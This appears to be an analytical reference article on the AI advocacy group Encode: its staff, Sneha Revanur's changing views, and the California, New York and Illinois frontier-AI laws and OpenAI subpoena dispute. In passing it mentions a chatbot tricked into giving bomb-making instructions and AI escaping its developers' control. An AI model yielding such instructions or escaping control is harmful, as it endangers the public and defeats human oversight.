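# Encode's leaders and staff: Sneha Revanur, Nathan Calvin, Adam Billen, Sunny Gandhi and colleagues

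## Who runs Encode, and how Sneha Revanur changed its direction

Encode is a small American advocacy group that campaigns for laws on artificial intelligence. Sneha Revanur founded it in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high-school student in San Jose, California, and it was called Encode Justice in its early years. It is best known for its work on state laws about frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. The laws define these models mainly by the computing power used to train them. They address catastrophic risk, the risk that an AI model causes mass casualties or very large damage, including by escaping human control.

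On its home page, Encode calls itself "pro-human pro-AI" and warns of bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberties and AI that escapes its makers' control. It claims partial credit for three state laws on frontier models, for the defeat of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that Congress considered in 2025, and for a better outcome when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, converted to a for-profit company. These are big claims for a small staff, and judging them requires knowing who holds which post and who did what.

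### Posts and staff

In August 2026 Encode listed ten people on its team page. Revanur, the founder and president, works from San Francisco. Sunny Gandhi and Adam Billen, both in Washington, are co-executive directors. Gandhi has a computer science degree from Indiana University and held technical jobs at NASA, Deloitte and a nuclear energy company. Billen studied data science, political science and Russian at American University. Nathan Calvin, who studied law and public policy at Stanford, is general counsel and vice president of state affairs. Before joining Encode, he worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI.

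Gandhi and Billen became Encode's co-executive directors recently, probably around the end of 2025. In October 2025, Encode's staff biographies *Sunny Gandhi* and *Adam Billen* gave their titles as vice president of political affairs and vice president of public policy. By March 2026 Encode listed both men as co-executive directors, although the biographies under the new titles still called them vice presidents. World Without Exploitation's undated profile *Adam Billen* calls him vice president after two separate fights over moratoriums on state AI regulation, the second of which came late in 2025. The exact month of the promotion is uncertain because Encode is slow to update its site (Gandhi's October 2025 biography still described him as an undergraduate). The titles had not changed again by August.

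The other six have narrower jobs. Brian McGrail, senior policy counsel, used to advise the Deputy Secretary of Commerce. Seve Christian directs California policy after seven years working in the state legislature, where they were the lead staffer on SB 53, California's 2025 transparency law for frontier models. Claire Larkin, Ben Snyder and Jesse Rothman are policy advisors. Larkin was chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Snyder worked on biosecurity policy at Texas A&M University. Rothman, who also manages coalitions, previously ran an AI task force at the Council on Criminal Justice. Holly Branco handles operations.

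In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*, an article for Fortune, Goldman (2025) counted three full-time employees at Encode in October 2025. Encode's team page listed ten people in August 2026, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the page doesn't separate full-time staff from the rest. In March 2026 the page had listed nine people, including three students: Revanur, then in her last year at Stanford; Kashyap Rajesh of Cornell, director of public education, who had built up Encode's student chapters; and Adrian Klaits of the University of Virginia, director of international affairs. By August, Rajesh and Klaits were no longer listed, and McGrail, Rothman and Branco had been added. The page then had no students on it, although Encode began as a network of high-school and college students.

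### Proposition 25 and the student network

In Drollette's *Interview with Sneha Revanur, “the Greta Thunberg of AI”* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 2024), Revanur traces Encode to an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into an algorithm that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The algorithm was twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future offenders as it was white defendants. Until she came across the investigation, she had assumed, as she thinks most people do, that algorithms were neutral.

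A couple of years later, a similar tool was on the ballot in her own state, California. Proposition 25, in November 2020, asked voters whether to keep Senate Bill 10, a 2018 law that would abolish cash bail and have every county use statistical risk scores in deciding who could go free before trial. According to Local News Matters' *Replacing cash bail* (2020), supporters wanted to end a system that frees rich defendants and holds poor ones, while opponents said the state would be giving a judge's authority to an algorithm.

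Early on, Encode Justice was one of 23 groups that signed the statement in Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Opposes California Proposition 25* (2020). The signatories argued that sellers marketed algorithmic risk tools as objective and scientific when the tools were racially biased, and that judges could adjust the scoring scales to jail more people. Much of the statement had little to do with software. It made a larger argument about police, judges and race, and objected to "preventive detention" without bail in nearly all felony cases and to the money that would go to probation departments.

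Voters rejected the measure with 56% against, according to *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020), a notice from the privacy research group EPIC. Revanur's recruits had run phone banks, contacted voters and made explanatory material, and she told Drollette that they "were eventually able to defeat the measure". That is generous to them, as it's hard to say more than that they took part in a winning campaign. By her own count they were 20 or 30 teenagers at the start, mostly from her school and neighbouring ones. The American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California, the Los Angeles public defenders' union and at least one bail bond business, which had put up a poster, also opposed the measure.

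The network grew quickly afterwards. In May 2023, *Sneha Revanur ’26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice*, a profile in The Williams Record, the student paper of the Massachusetts college she then attended, put its membership at 600 students in 40 countries. By the Bulletin interview, the figure was 900 members in 30 countries. The rise in members alongside a drop in countries suggests loose counting, though no one disputes that there were several hundred members. Members testified before state legislatures and city councils for limits on facial recognition. Encode also listed among their work AI literacy workshops in Chicago, seven policy memos and weeks of lobbying in Washington.

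Revanur advised the White House science office on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from 2022. When the project stalled that year, she and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, urging the office's nominated director to revive it. The office then published the Blueprint, though Revanur pointed out to Drollette that none of it was enforceable.

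Politico called Revanur "the Greta Thunberg of AI" in 2023. That September, TIME magazine published its first list of the hundred most influential people in AI, which Jacobs (2023), in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*, described as a mix of leaders, policymakers, artists and entrepreneurs. Revanur, at 18, was the youngest person on it, as Lokmat Times' *Time magazine’s 1st-ever top 100 AI list honours Indian talent* (2023) reported. An older biography, Encode's *Sneha Revanur*, also lists a White House roundtable with Vice President Kamala Harris, the 2024 World Economic Forum in Davos and places on lists by Mozilla and Forbes. More recently, the Federation of American Scientists chose her for its civil society award, which Encode's site records under *FAS AI Impact Awards Presented to Advocates, Entrepreneurs, Industry Experts, and Policymakers*. These honours measure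 attention more than effect, and Revanur has credited the attention to timing. She told Drollette that interest in AI exploded in 2023 and that her group had jumped in at exactly the right moment.

### From weak AI to strong AI

By then she was already changing her mind about what the danger was. She described the change most fully in a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems.

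Revanur said that in 2020 she expected society to hand more and more authority to AI, with criminal justice as the first example. She worried that people would overrate biased or unreliable systems and defer to them because that was efficient. Some friends who knew about her advocacy tried to reason with her about more powerful systems, but it "did not really do much". She changed her mind through daily use of language models, after OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college. She decided that she had been a sceptic about AI's capabilities who imagined the future in the wrong way, and that to avoid being blindsided again she would have to accept an uncomfortable amount of extrapolation. She now fears nearly the opposite of what she did in 2020, that society underestimates what AI will be able to do and isn't preparing for it.

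In Revanur's new picture, as in her old one, people gradually give AI control, but she has revised her assessment of AI itself.

Her statements from the time fit this story, except that the change took longer than the retelling suggests. Six months after ChatGPT came out, The Williams Record still described a group that worked on bias, privacy and surveillance and had recently added social media and job losses. The open letter she helped write that spring did acknowledge what she called a "growing tension" between present and longer-term harms. A later joint statement with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, rejected the choice between the two as false. She went further in the Bulletin interview, citing a chatbot that users had tricked into giving bomb-making instructions and a drug-discovery system that researchers had used to design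 chemical weapons. She also said people could lose meaningful control of AI. But she promised not to lose sight of the harms already happening, and the agenda she and Billen promoted later in 2024, in an interview that Encode reposted, called for rules by 2030 to protect young people's livelihoods and rights.

So for a year or more she held both views, and the organisation has never fully dropped the first. Its home page still lists child safety next to bioweapons. The group was working on bias and surveillance well before its founder took the larger risks seriously, which makes it less likely that it now keeps the near-term issues only to attract allies, as a critic could say.

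No argument persuaded Revanur, which is odd for someone whose job is persuasion. She thinks politicians work in much the same way. She told Qureshi that people underestimate how much politics responds to particular events and overestimate what good reasoning achieves. She also said that many advocates expect a "warning shot", perhaps a disruptive cyberattack, to open up options that are out of reach today, though she hopes it won't take one.

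### Why Encode gave up its volunteers

The second change was in method. Between 2020 and 2024, Encode Justice argued that it should be heard because it spoke for young people. In its 2023 open letter, it described itself as the world's largest network of young people working on AI and asked for "our generation's voice" in the debate. Revanur told The Williams Record that year that she wanted to pass the group on soon, so that it would stay with "a true young person". She is still its president, but Encode no longer presents itself as a youth movement, so her reason for handing over largely no longer applies.

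She gave Qureshi two reasons for the switch. First, building a network of unpaid high-school and college students is very hard work, and although the group could get many people to ring their member of Congress or turn out in a particular state, this seldom produced the political results it wanted. Second, people's opinions on AI are varied and often half-formed, so no organiser can truthfully claim to speak for the public, and Revanur did not want to overstate support that might not exist. Encode now looks for groups that already have a stake and a settled view, and lets them speak. Her examples include mothers whose children died after becoming attached to AI companions, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning, and conservatives who put the family first.

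Qureshi objected that the timing looked wrong, because the public has become very angry about AI and big technology companies, and a grassroots group ought to be better placed to use that anger than a team of professional lobbyists. Revanur answered with the two reasons above, which only partly meet the objection. Her evidence that volunteers don't deliver comes from years when few voters cared about AI, and most of her volunteers were students, many of them too young to vote. It doesn't show how a mass movement of adults would do in 2026, which Encode hasn't tried. She gives a better reply elsewhere in the interview: AI is the fastest-growing issue in American politics, but voters will not yet choose a candidate because of it, and won't at the 2026 midterms. If she's right, little of the public's anger can move legislators yet. That could change before 2028, which would weaken the case for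 coalitions over a mass movement.

Qureshi also raised the concern that coalition partners who want different things may agree only on the least ambitious demand. Revanur granted that this was fair, but said it matters less when the coalition is trying to stop something, because people with different ultimate goals will unite against a common enemy more readily than behind a common bill. Her main example was federal preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on AI. For bills that the group has to support, Encode keeps internal limits on what it will back. When a child-safety partner brings a bill, Calvin checks it for conflicts with free speech. Encode also relies on trust built over time. Allies who have worked with it for a year will call to ask about a line they dislike, and they are often persuaded. This account is plausible, but it covers how Encode wins arguments with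 its partners more fully than what it gives up to keep them.

### Politics as power

Both changes reflect Revanur's view of politics. She distinguishes the slow work of bills and hearings from building power, and says Encode is trying to build power. When Qureshi asked whether legislation could matter at all if AI as capable as people arrives within a few years, Revanur conceded that the new state laws may have little direct effect, because many companies were already writing the safety plans the laws require. She values the laws because they create offices, staff and expertise in states that could act fast if the federal government does not.

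Revanur's motto for working under this much uncertainty is "if you do everything, you will win", but a group of ten can't do everything, and Encode chose not to when it dropped its volunteers. The approach she describes is closer to working in stages. Encode finds something that a couple of AI companies already do voluntarily, gets it written into law for the whole industry, and leaves harder demands such as legal liability for later. Pushing too hard too early can make things worse, and she concedes that SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, may have had some of that effect.

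Revanur worries that AI will concentrate power in the presidency. She expects the executive branch to be the first part of government to grasp how powerful AI has become, and to leave Congress and the courts uninformed. The winner of the 2028 election might be in office during an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI systems improving their successors, and she asks whom anyone would trust with control of AI then. She proposes that Congress and the courts adopt AI faster so that they can keep up.

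Revanur's first campaign was to keep an algorithm out of California's courts, and six years later she wants the courts to adopt AI more quickly. These positions can be consistent, because a risk score that helps decide whether a defendant goes to jail is different from a tool that helps a judge's staff understand a technical case. But she didn't tell Qureshi which uses she had in mind, and the worry she had at 15, that busy officials will defer to a system because it saves them time, still applies to judges and congressional staff.

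Revanur tells would-be advocates that the job needs two habits of mind that weaken each other. The "soldier" builds relationships and sharpens messages, but can master a message without ever asking whether she believes it. The "scout" picks every claim apart, as people in AI safety circles like to do, and may be right about everything without getting anything done. Revanur became a soldier very young, and she thinks this made her slower to see catastrophic risk. She recommends that advocates stop now and then to ask what they have got wrong, and spend time with clever people who disagree with them and have no agenda, though she warns that the political benefits won't come right away.

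## Nathan Calvin and the state laws on frontier AI

Encode has tested Revanur's method of working in stages longest in state legislatures. Nathan Calvin, its Stanford-trained general counsel, leads that work. The Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard research centre, hosted a talk by Calvin in April 2026 and introduced him as "a central figure" behind SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI.

Calvin joined Encode after the effort began. In 2024 he was still senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and he had earlier spent a summer at the American Civil Liberties Union. He worked for the Action Fund on SB 1047, the more ambitious bill that preceded SB 53. The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 with Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

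In California, a co-sponsor is an outside organisation that formally backs a bill and joins the negotiations over its text. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that groups like hers are rarely so involved in the process in other states. The legislator still makes the decisions, and for both bills that was Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco. According to Calvin, Wiener became interested in AI risk through conversations in the city, published a bill that set out his intentions, and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation.

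### Calvin's case for SB 1047

In August 2024, shortly before the final votes, Calvin defended the bill in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. No existing model was then thought to meet that threshold. The bill also covered versions of such models that someone had spent another $10 million adapting. Developers would have to write a safety plan, test whether the model could cause "critical harm" (mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage), guard it against theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and hire an outside auditor each year. If a developer broke the rules and its model then caused such harm, the state attorney general could seek penalties.

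Calvin described most of this as turning into law the voluntary commitments on testing and security that the large companies had already made to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He didn't trust the companies to keep those commitments while racing to release products.

The bill's central legal requirement was that companies take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks. Calvin argued that they already have this duty under the ordinary law of negligence, which lets people sue when someone's carelessness harms them and makes no exception for harm done by a computer. He thought many people in the industry wrongly believed that nobody can sue a software company, because they had misread laws such as Section 230, a federal statute that shields websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Others cited the disclaimers in open-source licences, which bind only people who accept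 the licence and not a stranger injured by the model. So a company whose model caused a catastrophe might well face lawsuits with or without SB 1047. The bill did not impose strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was.

If SB 1047 only restated existing duties, there was little reason to pass it, because a bill that changed what companies did would be more than a restatement. Calvin answered that a company would find it much harder to overlook a duty in a statute than one that lawyers have to piece together from old court cases. That's probably true, but the stronger answer is that the safety plans, audits and whistleblower protections were new.

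Calvin also liked that liability works under uncertainty, because nobody pays for the feared harms if they never happen. Rodriguez objected that companies would bear the cost of compliance either way. Calvin put that cost at a single-digit percentage of training costs and compared it to insuring a house that will probably never burn down.

### The opposition and the veto

Calvin thought the reaction was far out of proportion to a bill with no licensing, strict liability or government testing. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned loudly against it. Google, the industry's trade associations and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, opposed it more quietly. The opposition grew louder even as Wiener softened the text. Some people said the bill would send startup founders to prison, based on an already deleted clause that required companies to submit documents under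 penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the bill didn't cover anyone who spent less than $100 million on a model. Calvin concluded that many opponents cared less about this bill than about stopping others that might follow. He may have been right about their motives, but some of their arguments against the bill were good.

The hardest objection concerned open-weight models, which a developer publishes for anyone to download and alter. Startups were exempt, but many of them build on models from companies such as Meta, which might stop publishing them if it had to answer for what strangers did with them. Calvin accepted that people raised this in good faith. In reply, he described a hypothetical future Meta model that could easily find ways to attack critical infrastructure and whose guardrail anyone could cheaply remove. He didn't think Meta should be able to release such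 a model and disclaim all responsibility for a foreseeable result. He also noted that the law wouldn't cover open models costing less than $100 million, which would keep improving. But his estimate of compliance costs leaves out the effect of legal uncertainty. Courts would have had to work out over years what counts as reasonable care for a model that nobody can recall, and a cautious company might have held back its models in the meantime.

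Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quotes the message at length in its analysis of SB 53.

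Calvin had addressed the objection about size a month earlier. He agreed that the threshold would miss some dangerous models, but compared it to a speed limit, which is arbitrary but clear. If someone could build a catastrophic model for $10,000, he said, no California law would keep it from spreading, so the state should focus on cases where it could have an effect. Newsom's objections are also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold and is no more tailored to how people use the models. The larger difference is that SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing to prevent it.

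### How SB 53 took shape

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for a better approach. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had written a letter against SB 1047 that Pelosi cited. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside checks on the companies' claims.

Wiener's new bill was already under way. At first it covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, and a Senate analysis included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) recorded no opposition. In July he added rules based on the experts' report. In a press release (Encode, 2025), Calvin said he was "thrilled" to co-sponsor a bill that built on the group's insights and made the companies' voluntary commitments binding. A week later the Assembly's privacy committee strengthened the bill.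 In its July analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), the committee compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams, and Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits from 2030.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. Smaller companies that train frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the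 authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. The law sets no standard for how safe a model has to be.

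### What the sponsors gave up

The audits didn't survive the summer. The committee's September analysis lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, and the main ones are these:

| Provision | Before the September amendments | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
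| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
| Power to change who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |

The cut in penalties is steep. For a first offence, SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost, which put the maximum at $10 million or more for any model it covered. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company subject to the law's main duties. Two smaller changes could matter as much. Outside testers, who may be the first to find a danger, lost their protection along with the other contractors. A company has to report the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained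 model) as a critical incident only if the theft leads to death or injury.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations still wanted further changes. They said that a $1 million penalty was too high for a paperwork error and that hackers might obtain the confidential summaries. They also objected to the revenue threshold because a small company can build a dangerous model. Newsom's expert group had also warned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example.

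Adam Billen spoke for Encode when the amended SB 53 came back to committee on 11 September. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, he still called Encode "youth led" and recalled bringing 20 high-school and college students to Sacramento a few weeks before. He warned that AI was following the path of unregulated social media. He said many companies had promised basic testing and openness, and the bill would be the first law to hold them to it.

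Billen also explained why such a contested subject had ended in near agreement. He credited long consultation with experts, companies and academics, above all the governor's working group, and a last round of talks with the governor's office and other interested parties. He said these talks had brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. The new duties for smaller developers did so, but the same amendments removed the audits, which the committee's analysis had tied to the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. The committee passed the bill 12 to 1. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent a lobbyist to support it, and the trade associations that still opposed it spoke briefly and thanked Wiener for his work.

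Seve Christian was the legislature's lead staffer on the bill during these negotiations. Christian has since joined Encode and knows the text well, but Encode can't claim that earlier work as its own. Calvin stayed involved throughout the negotiations, even though OpenAI had him served with a subpoena during them. He later accused the company of breaking the resulting law.

### Did SB 1047 prepare the way?

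Qureshi suggested to Revanur that SB 53 was an easier win than Encode makes it sound, because the bill was weaker than SB 1047 and new reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 had made politicians more worried about AI. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that these were fair points and that this hadn't been a victory against all odds. But she argued that SB 1047 had made SB 53 much easier to pass by bringing unions and Hollywood actors into a coalition, making legislators familiar with the idea of regulating frontier models, and prompting Newsom to convene the experts whose report became the core of SB 53.

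The documents support Revanur's last point. Newsom set up the group because of the veto, and the committee describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations. Calvin's interview supports the rest of her account and shows that she didn't invent it afterwards to redeem a defeat, because he made much the same argument before the outcome was known. When Rodriguez asked whether the campaign was using up political capital too early, Calvin told 80,000 Hours that political support was "more like a muscle that you build", and that the bill might need another session. He added that the opponents were building theirs too. It's harder to say how much credit belongs to Encode, which was one of three co-sponsors of a bill that a determined senator had wanted from the start.

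She also said SB 53 covers internal deployment, a company's use of its own model before or without releasing it, mainly because Encode and its allies negotiated hard against companies that wanted that provision removed. Much of the danger may arise at that stage, since the most capable models are often ones the public can't use.

The committee's two analyses partly fit Revanur's account. In July the bill would have made companies publish their assessments of internal use. By September they only had to send summaries to the emergency office, normally every three months, and the Chamber of Commerce and its allies still objected. The rule had survived pressure, but in a much weaker form. However, the experts' own report had argued for oversight of internal use, which gave Wiener a reason to keep the rule whatever his co-sponsors said, and the official papers don't record who argued for what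 in private. Revanur also loosely described the result as a secure channel through which lab employees can raise the alarm. The confidential summaries come from the companies, and employees who want to report a danger to the state go to the attorney general under separate rules.

### Do standards rise from state to state?

The more serious objection is that a weak law can do harm. If other states and Congress copy California's SB 53, it could become the most that any of them require. Revanur spoke to Qureshi the day after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires audits, and pointed out that the lack of an audit requirement in California's law hadn't stopped Illinois. She thinks one state's law makes the next one easier, because politicians elsewhere can see that a governor signed it, survived the lobbying and got credit for it.

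New York is a poor example of this. Its legislature had passed the RAISE Act by mid-July 2025, more than two months before Newsom signed SB 53, so California's law could have helped only with the governor, Kathy Hochul. The version the California committee described that July was also tougher than SB 53, with audits and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed the act in December without the audits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes their removal to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. New York did keep a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, much stricter than California's 15 days. A critic of SB 53 could argue that it gave Hochul a milder text to fall back on, and the timing fits, but industry would have pushed for a milder law anyway.

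Illinois is better evidence for Revanur's theory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in Chicago on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's report from the ceremony, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing a day later. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and large developers must undergo annual independent audits starting a year after that. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the law's definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the California and New York laws. Illinois therefore started from SB 53 and added to it, as Revanur's theory predicts.

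Encode says it helped to pass SB 315 and stood by Pritzker at the signing, but the bill also had more powerful supporters. Senator Mary Edly-Allen sponsored it. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it throughout, according to Capitol News Illinois, and the House passed it 110 to 0. NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and another technology association opposed it, arguing that there are no certified auditors or agreed safety standards yet. OpenAI's support is striking because, as Qureshi noted, it had opposed audits during the fight over SB 53. Revanur mainly credited OpenAI's own employees, who had begun to notice its lobbying and complain about it. She also mentioned pressure from groups like hers, though she didn't claim that Encode had changed the company's position, and she thought OpenAI had seen that fighting every bill was failing.

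The audits are also narrow. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains that an auditor will check whether a company follows its own published framework, but won't judge whether the model is dangerous or the safeguards are good enough. A company that promises little can pass easily, and several existing frameworks are too vague to audit. The centre still defends the law because the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to develop their methods and the requirement gives them a reason to.

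Standards have risen, but only part of the way back to those in SB 1047. Three states now have laws on frontier models, but none has restored that bill's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. Revanur believes SB 53 was probably the strongest bill Newsom would have signed in 2025, though this can't be tested. She also argued that without state laws, Congress could have passed a weak or voluntary federal standard, whereas groups defending those laws against attempts to override them can now refuse anything weaker. She agreed that SB 53 isn't enough for the country as a whole, and said that even the Illinois law leaves a lot of room for improvement.

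## The dispute with OpenAI over its restructuring and the subpoenas

While Calvin was negotiating SB 53, Encode was trying to stop OpenAI from changing its legal form. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns and the nonprofit in control. In late December 2024 it proposed turning that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors balance a stated public goal against shareholders' financial interests. The corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now had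 a rival company, xAI, was already suing OpenAI. He asked a federal court in Oakland for a preliminary injunction to block the conversion until a trial.

### The brief and the open letter

Encode supported that request in an amicus brief, a written argument to a court from someone who isn't a party to the case. The court's stamp on Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) is dated 27 December 2024, though a press release from Encode (2024) gives 29 December and Revanur has dated the brief to early 2025. At the time, Encode asked the court to hear it as the voice of the generation that will live with AI, a claim Revanur has since given up.

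Encode mainly argued that the conversion would weaken the directors' legal duties. Under Delaware law, a charity's directors must advance its charitable purpose. Directors of a public benefit corporation only have to weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns, and they owe no duty to the public. Encode also argued that the conversion would endanger two safeguards. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did, and a company that owes investors a return might not be able to keep that promise. The nonprofit's board could also cancel all equity if safety required it, a power that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described in a 2022 text message. Encode added that no amount of money could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a technology that OpenAI itself expected to transform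 society.

The brief was hard to dismiss because much of its evidence came from OpenAI's own statements. But Encode assumed that the nonprofit could use its formal powers in practice. The board had tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023, so the control that Encode called priceless had already proved hard to use.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief but refused the injunction in March 2025. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, she called it a "toss-up" whether there was a charitable trust, meaning a binding commitment on how OpenAI could use Musk's donations, and offered a fast trial on the question. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, by a pseudonymous blogger who isn't a lawyer, quotes her as finding that the public interest depended on the answer. Encode had argued only about the public interest,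 so its brief could have little effect until Musk proved that the trust existed.

The campaign then turned to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI as a charity and could act without Musk. In the open letter Not for Private Gain (2025), more than 30 people urged them to stop the restructuring. Its three main authors included Sunny Gandhi and Tyler Whitmer, the lawyer who had signed Encode's brief. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, signed the letter and said he was happy to see an effort that didn't involve Musk. The letter lists six safeguards that the plan would remove or leave in doubt: the priority of the mission over profit, a duty to the mission that the attorneys general could enforce, the cap on profits, a mostly independent board, nonprofit ownership of AGI, and the promise to help a rival.

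On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), Calvin and four co-signers called this a possible step in the right direction but said it might change little, because a controlling shareholder can choose directors but can't make them put the mission first if the law requires them to balance it against profit. The attorneys general could also supervise the nonprofit but not the company's own decisions. Calvin and his co-signers asked for a mission-first duty in the company's founding certificate. They also wanted the nonprofit to have the power to fire directors and executives, or an equally independent means of enforcement.

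OpenAI argued that it needed far more money than donors would give, and that investors wanted a simpler structure. It said the profit cap had made sense when one developer looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors. Its charter also says that safety advocacy alone isn't enough and that OpenAI has to be at the cutting edge to do its job. On this view, a nonprofit with too little money would fail at its mission even if its safeguards were perfect.

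Early signs suggested that OpenAI saw Musk behind its other critics. In May 2025, its lawyers answered a separate coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations in a letter to California's attorney general, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action*. *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*, a critical commentary, says the letter heavily targets Musk and conflates his interests with other people's.

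### Two subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, which parties to a lawsuit can send to outsiders. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two in early August 2025, one to Encode and one to Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy brought Calvin's to his home on a Tuesday evening as he and his wife sat down to dinner. SB 53 was then in its last weeks of negotiation.

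Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later published the nine requests for documents, and the blogger thezvi transcribed them in *OpenAI #15*. Five concerned possible ties to Musk, and two of those also covered Meta, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. A sixth sought documents about bids to buy OpenAI, including one from February 2025. The remaining three went well beyond Musk. They sought the name of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates; all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it; and all documents about SB 53, a bill that protects whistleblowers, or its potential impact on OpenAI. The last request would have included Calvin's messages about the bill with legislators and former OpenAI employees.

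Encode refused to hand anything over. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had explained to OpenAI that Musk didn't fund it, and had heard nothing since. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that Encode worried that OpenAI would read its texts and that its conversations with legislators would leak. In September the San Francisco Standard reported the demands about Musk. Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe the demand about that bill, because he didn't want a quarrel between Encode and OpenAI to distract from it. He told the full story on X on 10 October 2025, in a thread that drew about six million views.

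### Intimidation or routine procedure?

Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. He said that Encode had never spoken to Musk. He conceded that a subpoena about Musk and Encode's funders might have been in good faith, but said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about a bill to regulate it while the legislature was still debating that bill. He connected this demand to OpenAI's lobbying of Newsom. The company had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements.

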